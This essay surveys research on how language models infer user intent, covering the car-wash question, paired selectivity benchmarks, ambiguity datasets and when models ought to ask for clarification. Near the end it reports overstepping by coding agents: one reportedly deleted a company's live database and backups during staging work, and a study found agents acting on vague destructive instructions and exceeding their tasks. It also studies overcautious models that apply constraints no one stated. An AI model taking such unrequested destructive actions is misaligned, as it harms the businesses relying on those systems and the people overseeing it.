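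A model can also answer "drive" because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to questions of this kind. Li and colleagues propose testing for this by asking about going to the same car wash to buy a gift card, which doesn't require bringing the car. A model that took the constraint in the original question into account should switch to walking, while a model that always gives the safe answer will still answer "drive". The 2020 blogger's principle that one right answer can prove knowledge is therefore little help when there are only two possible answers.

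This is a paired test, and Li and colleagues score it by what they call selectivity:

S = P(drive-type answer | constraint applies) − P(drive-type answer | constraint does not apply)

A "drive-type answer" is whichever option satisfies the constraint, such as hiring a van to move a couch. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always outputs "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a model that picks at random also scores 0.

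In the main test, GPT-5.4 chose the drive-type answer in 91.6% of trials where the constraint applied and in 30.6% where it did not. Its selectivity, the difference between these two rates, was 0.610. An ordinary test, with only the first kind of question, would have measured 91.6% accuracy. Its average accuracy across both versions was (91.6 + 69.4) / 2 = 80.5%.

The gap between those two scores always equals half the difference between the model's two error rates. GPT-5.4 applied a constraint that wasn't there 30.6% of the time and missed a real one 8.4% of the time, so the gap was (30.6 − 8.4) / 2 = 11.1 percentage points. Ordinary tests therefore overstate the accuracy of a model that usually errs by being too cautious.

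### How much the distance matters

Li and colleagues also measured how strongly the distance pulls a model toward walking. They took seven open models, whose probabilities anyone can inspect, and calculated a score from the probabilities of the two answers:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score favours walking. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for the car wash and once for a coffee shop, where the user doesn't need to bring anything. A model that treated the car as required at the car wash would favour driving there at every distance.

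None of the seven models worked like that. The score for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as the score for coffee, but from a lower starting point (the correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.97). Qwen3-32B, for example, switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash, so it would still have recommended walking to a car wash one kilometre away.

Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, because it had only a weak preference for walking to begin with. For coffee 10 metres away, it gave odds of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of walking, while Qwen3-32B gave odds of more than 4,000 to 1. Having to wash the car lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by an average of 2.5 and Qwen3-32B's by 2.9. GPT-OSS-120B therefore reached the right answer despite responding slightly less to the constraint than Qwen3-32B, which got it wrong.

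A sensible reader's score might also fall with distance. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the car is already at the car wash should give walking some probability when the distance is short, but never more than 30%. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B gave odds of about 130 to 1 for walking. Those odds would make sense only if the car were more than 99% likely to be there already, and the prompt's ambiguity doesn't justify that much confidence.

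The researchers read off the probabilities of the answers without letting the models write anything first. Hay told IBM that the models failing the question were typically small or had their "thinking" mode switched off. A forum user's tests give this some support, since the user found that Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly with reasoning on. But the same user reported that GPT-5.2's answer was to walk even at a high reasoning setting, and the small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was one of the five models that were always right in Wunderlich's test.

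Li and colleagues repeated the test with a petrol station and a tyre shop. In the second scenario, the user has a flat tyre and the shop is 80 metres away. They count "drive" as correct, but elsewhere in the paper they use driving on a flat tyre as an example of an action whose precondition isn't met. A sensible person might well walk over and ask for help. I would not blame a model for disagreeing with the reference reading.

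### The 500-prompt test

To find out how common such failures are, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts, called the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), and gave them to 14 models. 142 of the prompts are basic scenarios with an unstated constraint, and the models answered these correctly 84.2% of the time on average. But when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question, the average was 61.5%. For the other four families of constraint, such as a service that is not offered, it was between 82% and 93%.

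GPT-OSS-120B, the model that had always favoured driving to the car wash, came last. It answered 70.6% of the constraint questions correctly but only 31.7% of those where an object had to be present.

The wording of the cue also affected accuracy. Nineteen of the scenarios had three versions, with cues of different strengths. The car wash, for example, was "literally 50 meters from my front door", a ten-minute walk away or about two miles away. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strongest cue and 84.3% with the weakest. A user who stresses how close the place is therefore makes a wrong answer more likely. The user is then part of the cause, but it is hard to call them careless, because distance would be relevant to almost any other question about walking or driving.

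HOB also includes versions of its scenarios with the constraint removed, and accuracy on these was only 73.9%. This suggests that some of the correct answers came from caution. But the two versions of a scenario differ in length by about ten words on average, so something other than the constraint may have changed the answer.

### CORE-100 and its human raters

The researchers then built a stricter set, CORE-100, in which the two versions of each scenario differ by a very small edit, such as a lamp in place of a couch. They started with 141 candidates and had five people judge every version. They kept the 100 scenarios in which at least four of the five agreed on the action and the edit reversed the action they preferred. Ten models then answered each version seven times, choosing between two labelled options.

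| | Drive-type answer, constraint present | Drive-type answer, constraint absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.816 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.714 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 |

All ten models applied a constraint that wasn't there more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real constraint, so an ordinary test would have ranked it first. It came fourth on the paired test because it applied the constraint in 18% of the trials where there was none.

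The human score is biased upward, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because it comes from the same ratings that were used to select the scenarios. If four out of five people have to agree on each version, the raters can't score below 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on the selected scenarios. A new group would probably score somewhat below 0.867. DeepSeek V4 Pro's tiny lead over the raters and the small deficits of the next few models therefore mean little. Llama 4 Scout's deficit is too large for this bias to explain.

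The rejected scenarios help show when a model is at fault. One depended on the rules for passport appointments at a post office, and the raters ignored the constraint however the researchers worded it, because the rules aren't common knowledge. Another relied on jewellers not replacing watch batteries, but many do. A model that missed those constraints would have done no worse than a competent person.

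The rejected scenarios also included A1-001, which is the number of the car wash scenario in HOB. CORE-100 seems to have kept HOB's numbering. If so, the researchers' own version of the car wash question failed their validation, even after a rewrite. The recorded reason doesn't specify whether the raters disagreed about the answer or the scenario broke another rule, such as the one on natural wording. In either case, the viral question may be a worse test of reading than the scenarios it inspired.

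The models again did worse with absent objects in those better scenarios. The ten models gave the drive-type answer in 73% of trials when an object had to be present, compared with 92% to 100% for the other families. GPT-5.4 gave it in 47% of the object trials. When a user asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on their car, the models chose driving 46% of the time on average. The raters agreed on these answers, and two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, never missed a constraint of this kind, so the intent was readable and the failures count against the models' ability.

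A model also misreads a prompt when it applies a constraint that isn't there, but this error usually does less harm. Someone who drives 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little petrol, while someone who walks to have their car washed has to go home for the car. Selectivity counts both errors equally, which suits a test of reading, but a user choosing an assistant might sensibly prefer the more cautious model.

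An apparent failure can even be the grader's mistake. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 a description of each scenario's constraint and had it grade some of the CORE-100 answers. On versions where the constraint no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When it saw only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it made no such mistakes.

### Whether the models know the missing fact

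If a model knows that a car has to be at the car wash and still says to walk, more knowledge won't help it. Wu, Xue and colleagues examined this in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026) with SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 prompts. Each prompt asks for help with something that can't work and includes numbers that invite a calculation. Typical tasks are carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The right response is to point out the problem instead of supplying a plan.

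The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, did so in 54.8% of cases, and eight models were below 30%. Wu and colleagues tried candidate prompts on a strong model, kept those it failed and rewrote those it passed to hide the problem better, so these numbers don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. People would also do badly on a test made up only of riddles that had already fooled them.

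Some models mentioned the problem and then helped anyway. Wu and colleagues took these cases from four models and asked again in other ways, for instance by asking only about the underlying fact. More than 90% of the new replies identified the problem and declined the task. The researchers conclude that the misleading request suppresses knowledge the models already have.

That is convincing for the replies the researchers retested, but those replies had already mentioned the problem, so the result could hardly have been different. They did not ask the separate questions when a reply had gone straight into the calculation without mentioning the problem. Such replies made up 29% to 60% of the total, depending on the model, and in those cases the model may or may not have been able to state the fact if asked.

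The finding weakens the excuse that the user left out a necessary fact. If a model's answer includes that fact and then gives a plan that assumes it is false, the omission can't have caused the failure. The user may still have caused it by mistakenly asking for something impossible, but a capable adviser who noticed the mistake would have pointed it out.

### Instructions that fix the answer

If a general instruction made models notice such constraints, one could argue that users or application builders should include it. Jo found one that seemed to work. It has the model fill in each part of STAR, a job interview scheme that stands for situation, task, action and result, before answering. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 to 17 correct answers out of 20. The model had described the task as something to do with the car in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person to the car wash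 in the three failures.

In the follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested the template by itself on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it scored 100 out of 100. Jo then tested it as part of the more than 60 lines of standing instructions for InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product. The model got 0 of 20 right with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to give its conclusion before it has worked through the template. In one separate trial, the model opened its reply with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, and ended by telling the user to drive. Because the model writes in order, the steps came too late to affect the opening.

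This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The long prompt also told the model that it was a candidate in a job interview, and Jo didn't run a version without the "specifics" line. Jo also didn't ask Sonnet 4.6 the bare question, so the perfect score may be due more to the new model than to the template. The trials do show that standing instructions can determine whether the answer is right. When those instructions make it wrong, the application builder caused the failure.

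Jo asked only about washing the car, so the template may have made the model favour driving. Li and colleagues checked for this by testing four models in CORE-100 with three general instructions, which were to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, and to break the goal into steps. The last is close to what Jo's template does. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction gave an improvement that was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, with DeepSeek R1's selectivity rising by 0.041 when it was told to break the goal into steps.

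Listing the conditions raised the share of HOB prompts that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%, but it lowered the model's selectivity on CORE-100 by 0.044. The two sets differ in format and grading, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the prompt was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on questions with a real constraint hardly changed, but it applied constraints that weren't there far more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. A test containing only questions with a real constraint would have missed this problem. Wu and colleagues also report large gains from instructions such as checking first whether a task is feasible, but they measured these gains only on impossible tasks, where a model that objected to everything would do very well.

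So there is little reason to blame a user for leaving out a general instruction to think harder. Stating the relevant fact works better. When the researchers added a clause saying, for example, that the couch was far too heavy to carry, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%, while an irrelevant clause about the couch's cover made no difference. But a user who knows to mention this fact has usually answered the question already.

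### Newer models and the published answer

Later results on the original question come mostly from informal polls. Opper's *I want to wash my car*, online by May 2026, polled 50 models and received 44 votes, 28 of them for walking. In another Opper poll, online by June, 22 models chose walking and 12 chose driving. A smaller Opper poll, online by September, included two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All four models in it chose driving, and GPT-5.6 Sol's stated reason was that walking would leave the car behind.

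The polls tested different sets of models, so they don't measure a trend. By September, the question and its answer had also been public for seven months. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, said that the question no longer worked as a test because it was on Reddit and the models had learned it. The polls from May and June suggest that not all of them had. Seeing the discussion doesn't always help either. In one of Opper's polls, Sonar Pro found an online discussion of a car wash 100 metres away, noted that 50 metres was even shorter, and recommended walking.

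If a new model has learned the published answer, "drive" is even weaker evidence that it understood the question. Memorising the answer would raise its accuracy on the original question, but wouldn't by itself lead it to answer "walk" when the errand is to get a gift card.

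## How intent inference is measured when several readings are possible

The gift-card errand is a useful check because people agree that the answer should change. People don't agree about many other prompts, so anyone scoring a model's reply must first decide what the user meant. This reference reading can come from whoever wrote the prompt, a vote among independent raters, or what real users say and do after the reply.

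### Whose reading counts

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected ambiguous English sentences in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*. In one, it is March, and a couple plan to schedule their wedding for "next December". Nine raters judged the claim that this meant next year. Three thought it was true, four thought it was false, and two thought the sentence left the question open.

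Suppose a user types in March, "Find a venue for our wedding next December", meaning December of the following year, and the model lists venues for this year. The model is wrong if its response is compared with what the user intended or with the user's next message ("No, I meant next year"). If the response is compared with raters' interpretations instead, the model chose the most common reading, and the user looks careless for not naming the year.

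The user's intention determines whether the user got what they wanted, but not whether anyone could have inferred that intention from the prompt. Raters' readings are better evidence of that, and therefore of whether the failure shows a lack of ability. A user's correction has a great advantage over both because it comes from a real need, but users send the same correction whether their first message was clear or hopelessly ambiguous. When a researcher writes the prompt, nobody wants the answer. Marcus and Davis, for example, didn't need advice on wearing a swimsuit to court, so their intention was only a decision about how to grade the model's answer.

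### Listing every reading

A test can avoid choosing one reading by asking the model for all of them. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) uses questions that people typed into Google, such as when the first Harry Potter film came out. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer. For the Harry Potter question they found two, the London premiere on 4 November 2001 and the cinema release on 16 November. They then rewrote the question for each answer, changing as little as possible, so that only that answer would be right. The model has to produce the same answers and rewritten questions.

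Two numbers describe how well the model's list matches the annotators' list:

recall = readings on both lists / readings on the reference list

precision = readings on both lists / readings on the model's list

Suppose raters find four readings of "Tell me about Mercury": the planet, the god, the metal and the singer. A model lists the planet, the metal and the American car brand. It found two of the raters' four readings, so its recall is 2/4 = 0.50, and two of its own three readings match theirs, so its precision is 2/3 = 0.67. A model that lists every possible reading will have high recall and low precision, and one that always gives a single safe reading will have the reverse. Researchers often combine the two in a score called F1, which here is 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67) = 0.57.

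The car brand is a real meaning of "Mercury", and the model lost marks for it only because no rater thought of it. If a rater had, the reference list would have five readings, and the same reply would score 0.60 for recall and 1.00 for precision.

In real data, Min and colleagues found that 47% of questions had several answers when one annotator worked on each question. In the two sets where they used two annotators and usually a checker, the shares were 51% and 56%, although the 56% set also contained more of the difficult questions. Two annotators' lists of answers to the same question agreed with an F1 of only 60.8%, so a careful person working alone would also miss some of the reference readings.

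No one asked the people who typed the questions what they meant, either. Most people who ask when a film came out presumably mean in cinemas. A model that gives only that date very probably satisfies the user, but its recall is 0.50.

Liu and colleagues set a similar task with sentences instead of questions. The model receives a sentence and a claim, writes out the sentence's possible readings, and labels the claim true, false or undecided under each one. In one example, the sentence is "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" and the claim is that the cat was not hit. The claim may be true if the speaker is worried, but it is false if the speaker is breaking bad news.

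Seven of nine raters chose "undecided" for the item containing "I'm afraid", and two chose "false". When the researchers replaced that phrase with "I'm worried" or "I'm sorry to share that", all nine agreed on the answer for each version. A majority vote on the original would have recorded one reading and treated the two dissenters as mistaken. Yet when raters saw the possible readings of such sentences written out, 93.7% of them on average accepted every correct one. A poll that takes one answer from each person, like Rapidata's poll of 10,000 people on the car wash, can't show how many saw both readings.

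When GPT-4 was new, people checked its readings of 50 sentences and found them acceptable for 32%. The dataset's own readings passed the same check about 90% of the time, but that is an expert standard, because linguistics students wrote them and the researchers revised them. GPT-4 also gave contradictory answers for 76% of the pairs of readings tested, agreeing that the sentence might mean either one, that it could only mean the first, and that it could only mean the second.

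The method does not work for every question, so *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) leaves some out when scoring responses. A request for a dog's name is clear but has no finite list of right answers, so the score has no denominator. For questions like "Who won?", on the other hand, the only sensible reference response is a general request for more context.

### Detecting that a prompt is ambiguous

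A simpler task is to judge whether a prompt is ambiguous at all. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) contains about 12,000 queries, each labelled as ambiguous or not. ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, classified 54% of the test queries correctly on average, little better than a coin flip. The smaller models tended to call every query ambiguous.

However, the labels treat some fairly clear queries as ambiguous. "Tell me about the source of Nile" is labeled ambiguous because there is a board game called *Source of the Nile*, and the model is supposed to ask whether the user means the game. Almost no one does, so a model would lose a mark for sensibly describing the river. "Suggest me some gifts for my mother" is also labeled ambiguous, but it is only underspecified, since it's obvious what the user wants.

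"When did he land on the moon?" is a better test item because no reader could know who "he" is. But Zhang and colleagues obtained queries of this type partly by cutting the context down to one sentence, and the same words would be clear in a conversation about Neil Armstrong. The average of 54% therefore doesn't separate real failures to notice ambiguity from reasonable decisions to ignore a remote possibility.

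### Inferring the task from examples

Tamkin and colleagues handle this problem better in an experiment where people and models label sentences X or Y, because they control when the examples reveal the intended rule. Suppose "The critic is in the restaurant" is labeled X and "The butterfly is in the river" is labeled Y. X could mean that the sentence mentions a human or that it mentions an indoor place. The label for "The boar is in the theatre" shows which is meant, because a boar isn't human but a theatre is indoors.

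In a second part of the study, the reader labelled up to twenty sentences without any instruction and learned the right label after each guess. If the two features vary independently and each is present half the time, the chance that *k* labelled sentences still fit both rules is (1/2)^(k−1). This chance is 50% after two sentences, about 6% after five and roughly one in 500,000 after twenty.

The researchers compared human participants and language models with an ideal learner, which guesses until the examples single out one rule and never errs afterwards. A wrong answer is bad luck until that point, and the reader's mistake from then on, because the examples contain everything needed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the best model of 2022, did clearly better than the human participants but, like every other model, fell well short of the ideal, so it was at fault by the ideal learner's standard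 but not by an ordinary person's.

Building the sentences from templates made this control possible. However, few users would ask for unexplained labels on sentences about boars in theatres, so the experiment shows how well a reader can combine clues but not how often users supply enough of them.

### Recovering what a speaker implies

Users also mean things they don't state. In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) tested people and models on seven kinds of non-literal or implied meaning by having them select an interpretation of what a speaker said. A similar question might give the exchange about the pint of milk and offer three interpretations: there is no milk but more is coming (the reference reading), the speaker is merely announcing a trip (too literal), or the speaker dislikes milk (a distractor).

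The largest models scored well and, like people, tended to choose the literal interpretation when they were wrong. The models had more trouble when the meaning depended on someone breaking a social expectation. A literal misreading is easier to correct than a random one because the user can see which words the model took at face value.

By 2026, models matched people on some easy cases. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 27B got every item right on inferences such as "some guests left" to "not all of them did". But Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got every such item right when the researchers hid the speaker's sentence. They had evidently guessed the likely belief from general knowledge, so a perfect score on these items does not prove that a model understood the speaker.

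On harder, constructed items, people scored 91% and the best model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 81%. On implied meanings from naturally occurring language, people scored 78% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 60%, while every other model did worse than random guessing. The gap is evidence that the models are worse than people at inferring what a speaker means. But people also missed 22% of the natural items, and a speaker who relies on such subtle hints must accept some of the risk of being misread.

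### Training a model to list readings

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model, IntentRL, to reason about a request and then write up to five possible readings, each with its own answer, instead of silently choosing one reading. In one of their examples, a user asks a film database to "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget could apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and each reading needs a different database query.

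They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score depended on how many answers the reference contained:

- If there were several, the reward was recall, the matched answers divided by the reference answers.
- If there was only one, the reward was precision, the matched answers divided by the answers the model gave.

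For the film request, one correct query scores 1/2 and both score 1. Adding three useless queries does not lower the score. For a request with a single reading, the right query plus one useless query scores 1/2. The model therefore has to work out whether a request has one reading or several. For questions about a text, where two correct answers may differ in wording, a match could also receive partial credit.

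Clear requests far outnumbered ambiguous ones in the data, so the researchers repeated the ambiguous ones until they made up three quarters of the training examples. Without this step, the model learned to give one answer to nearly every request and found every reading for only 9.2% of ambiguous database requests, compared with 74.1% with it.

The current version of the paper also covers larger models, which received instructions to look for several readings but no special training. These are the results for ambiguous requests on Ambrosia, a set of database questions:

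| | Recall | Precision | Every reading found |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentRL (4 billion parameters) | 82.4% | 77.5% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 50.3% | 45.7% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.5% | 51.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 46.2% | 48.9% | 18.3% |

GPT-5.4 found every reading in only 16% of cases on Ambrosia, a poor result for a model that was strong in March 2026. More reasoning had helped only a little, since the figure was 8.4% at low effort. But IntentRL had trained on more than 3,000 requests from Ambrosia and had learned what the dataset's makers count as a reading. On AmbiQT, a dataset IntentRL had not seen, it found every reading in 49.1% of cases, compared with 38.2% for Qwen3 235B. Its lead over Qwen3 was about 56 percentage points on Ambrosia but only 11 on AmbiQT, which suggests that much of the Ambrosia lead came from familiarity with the dataset. Saparina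 and Lapata didn't run GPT-5.4 or Gemini on AmbiQT.

IntentRL also treated clear questions as ambiguous. On clear questions about a short text, its answers included the right one 90.9% of the time, but its precision was only 40.7%, or roughly two answers per question. The researchers argue that extra readings are better than a silent wrong guess when safety is at stake. For everyday questions, though, this is the kind of hedging that InstructGPT was prone to. The judge for these answers was also Qwen3 4B, the model from which they had trained IntentRL. They report that a much larger judge differed from it in accuracy by only 1.4% on average. The database results need no such judge, because a program can run the queries and compare their results.

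### Asking the same question again

One way to test whether a model is undecided between readings is to have it answer the same question many times and check whether each reading appears. Saparina and Lapata tried this with the untrained Qwen3 4B. On the ambiguous database requests, recall was 21.2% with one answer and 24.2% with either five or ten, and the pooled answers never covered every reading. On questions about a text, ten attempts raised the share of fully covered questions from 10.6% to 18.7%.

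The researchers conclude that the model's probabilities don't contain the other readings. This may be too strong, because they sampled each next word from only the likeliest candidates, up to a combined probability of 80%. A reading with a 15% probability might never have appeared.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues measured how much an ambiguous sentence lowered the probability a model gave to text that followed from each reading. They compared this with a version of the sentence in which they had swapped a noun, such as "library" for "school". GPT-3 favoured all the genuine readings over the altered sentence in 75.7% of cases, where chance was 32.8%, but it could write out acceptable readings only 2% of the time. The altered sentences were fairly easy to reject, but the result suggests that a model can allow for a reading it would not list.

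On either account, a user who asks a question five times and gets the same answer each time may take this as a sign that the prompt was clear, when the model has only repeated its first choice of interpretation.

### Goals the user never stated

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) studies requests that leave out part of the goal because the user has a false belief about the situation. In the paper's example, a customer tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the customer's current account and triggers overdraft fees.

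The test used 500 planning puzzles on subjects such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. In a block puzzle, the user might want block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and the robot holding block 2, while the robot has been given only the goal for block 5. The model under test was given the robot's incomplete goals, the real starting position, the user's mistaken belief about that position, and the plan the user expected. It then had to name all the user's goals. In a second round, it could first ask questions of a simulated user, a DeepSeek model that had the full list of goals.

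No model asked a question unless told to. After asking, Google's Gemma-4-26B found 66% of the hidden goals in the block puzzles, up from 33%, and the share of puzzles in which it got them exactly right rose from 18% to 55%. But in the puzzles about planetary rovers, Qwen3.5-27B got the hidden goals exactly right slightly less often after asking, in 52% of puzzles, down from 56%. In the block puzzles, the share of Qwen's answers that included goals the user didn't have also rose after asking, from 25% to 38%.

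The gains are hard to interpret because DeepSeek often just recited the goals. Reciting them shows that a model can take in what it is told, which is useful but isn't intent inference. At other times DeepSeek made false claims, such as that the goals in the robot's file were complete.

The puzzles have exact reference goals because the researchers constructed them, but even a perfect reader might not have been able to recover those goals. The plan shows how the user expects things to end up, and some of that end state may be a by-product. If block 3 finishes on block 4, the user may have wanted it there or may only have needed it out of the way. The study had no human participants and no ideal learner like the one in the labelling experiment, so its scores can't show how much of the failure was due to the models. It also covered only open models, and many runs of Llama and Mistral never finished.

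### Misread intent in real conversations

Real users rarely send a prompt without any earlier context. The person looking for a wedding venue may have mentioned the year three messages earlier. Most of the tests above leave out such history. The questions about a text included one or two earlier turns, and Saparina and Lapata found that ignoring those turns was one of the errors in IntentRL's answers.

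*MonitrLLM* (2026) examined 194 real conversations, along with the users' ratings and notes on how things turned out. Something went wrong in 45 of them, and the most common problem, in 15 cases, was that the model misinterpreted or reframed the request. Users gave these conversations an average rating of 2.80, compared with 4.54 where nothing failed. A third of the failures is a large share, but with so few cases the true share could easily be anywhere between 20% and 47%, even if the sample was representative.

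The notes were essential because many replies looked fine in the transcript but missed the user's actual goal and were useless to them. Independent raters who saw only the transcript would have passed these replies, which is a strong reason to consult users. But if a careful outsider can't tell from the conversation that the model misunderstood, the model may not have had enough information either, and the misreading may not be its fault.

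Researchers who have no such notes look for other signs of trouble in what users do. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) studied what users wrote after replies they had marked as dissatisfying in 107 ChatGPT dialogues. These signs are good evidence that a user was unhappy, but they don't show that the model misread the prompt, because a factual error can also annoy someone whose question the model understood.

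*TRACE* (2026) uses a language model to detect more specific signs, such as a follow-up that begins "What I actually meant was...". The detecting model's instructions define this kind of message as a repair made "because AI misunderstood". Under that definition, the AI is at fault regardless of what the first prompt said. A user who forgot to name the year and then supplied it would count as having been misunderstood.

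*Mind the Goal* (2025) has a similar bias in its list of causes. It measures how often a workplace chatbot achieves what employees want, counting rephrased and abandoned requests among the signs of failure, and sorts the failures into seven types. These include failures to understand language, refusals and system errors. The closest to a user's mistake is asking about something the chatbot doesn't support. Shao and colleagues did have categories for omissions by the user, and found such omissions in a large share of the Claude.ai conversations that ran into trouble. If an employee forgets to give the date when asking for a meeting room and gets one for the wrong day, none of the seven types can record that the date was missing.

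## Guessing, asking, hedging and refusing

The chatbot had no way of knowing which day the employee wanted the meeting room, so booking the wrong day is poor evidence about its ability to read. It may still be at fault for booking a room at all, since it could have asked which day, listed the rooms free on each day this week, or declined.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a prompt has two possible readings and the likelier one has probability *p*. A wrong guess costs the user *L*, and a clarifying question costs *c*, which is the time it takes to read and answer it. A model that guesses is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so guessing costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. The model should ask when

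(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a wrong guess wastes ten minutes (*L*) and a question takes one (*c*). If the probability *p* that the guess is right is 0.80, guessing wastes two minutes on average, so the model should ask. At *p* = 0.95, guessing wastes half a minute on average, so the model should guess. The two options are equal at *p* = 1 − *c*/*L*, which is 0.90 here.

When *p* = 0.95, a model that follows this rule will still misread one user in twenty. Those users are unlucky, and it would be odd to blame the model for a decision that saves users time overall.

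The model can also hedge by covering both interpretations, which gives the user some extra reading, *h*. The best choice among guessing, asking and hedging then depends on which of (1 − *p*) × *L*, *c* and *h* is smallest. "Room 4 is free today and on Thursday" takes a few seconds to read, so hedging is better there than guessing or asking. Hedging is probably not the best choice for a wedding speech, because the user would have to read two complete speeches.

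The rule works only if the model can estimate roughly how likely each reading is, because a model that is wrongly certain will never ask. The user also has to notice a wrong guess quickly, or *L* could be far more than ten minutes. Finally, the question has to get a useful answer. If it does so only with probability *r*, the model should ask when *r* × (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *c*. At *p* = 0.80, a question that works 40% of the time saves 0.8 minutes on average but takes one minute, so the model should guess.

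### Actions that nobody can undo

In a chat, *L* is usually the time it takes to read a wrong answer and try again. But if a software agent might delete a file that took 40 hours to make, *L* is 2,400 minutes. With *c* still at one minute, the agent should ask unless *p* is above about 99.96%.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident of this kind at a company called PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It deleted the company's live database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

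The researchers tested whether agents become more careful when more is at stake. They wrote 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of a codebase, and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared or live systems. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the damage would be contained and in 64.0% when it would spread. Under the rule, they should have held back far more often when *L* was much larger, since only one in sixteen wordings at each level of risk was fully explicit.

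When the instruction named a unique object, the agent affected a wrong one in 9.6% of the runs in which it acted. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", it did so in 75.1%. Across the five combinations of model and program, agents affected the wrong object or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. These rates don't predict how often accidents happen in everyday use, because the researchers had switched off the usual requests for confirmation and used models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, that weren't the strongest available.

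The program around the model also affected how often it asked questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex program but in only 10.5% inside another program, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a specific tool for it. If so, developers who leave out such a tool share the fault for some of the guesses.

### The objection that questions are annoying

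Marina Danilevsky, Chris Hay's colleague at IBM, partly supports his complaint that clarifying questions would soon get annoying. She told IBM Think that "people would go crazy" if a model always asked what they meant, but also that people get mad when it jumps to conclusions.

Both are right about a model that always asks. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are nearly clear (*p* = 0.99) and 20 are not (*p* = 0.70), with *L* at ten minutes and *c* at one minute. Users lose 100 minutes with a model that always asks, 68 with one that never asks (8 on the clear requests and 60 on the unclear ones), and 28 with one that asks only about the unclear requests (8 + 20).

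Annoyance raises *c*. If each question is as unpleasant as losing four minutes, the model should guess even on the 20 unclear requests, where guessing wastes three minutes on average. The objection is therefore about the size of *c*, for which there is little evidence. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, cite studies in which users of search engines and older conversational systems did engage with clarifying questions, but say that similar studies of chatbots are still needed.

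*ClarEval* (2026), a test of eleven coding agents, penalises redundant questions on the grounds that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones.

Hay's objection is strongest for the car wash question itself. A wrong answer wastes perhaps two minutes of walking. Even with a 30% chance of misjudging where the car is, guessing wastes an average of 0.6 minutes, which is less time than asking would take.

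### Why chat models tend to guess

Developers train chat models partly on people's comparisons of replies. A rater might compare two replies to a request, a full answer and a clarifying question. The rater doesn't see what would have happened after the question, so the full answer looks more helpful even if it rests on a guess. Many such comparisons train the model to answer at once.

Herlihy and colleagues propose this explanation and add that raters differ from users. A rater may like a long reply that covers every possibility, while the user has to read it and find the relevant part. The same training could therefore encourage both guessing and hedging.

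They first checked how often the problem arises. A language model sorted 600 English requests from a public collection of chats and labelled more than 23% as severely underspecified, meaning that a good answer was difficult without more information. One example was a request for places to park near 72nd Street. GPT-4 usually answered such requests directly. The 23% figure depends on how accurately the model labelled the requests, and the researchers list human checks as a next step.

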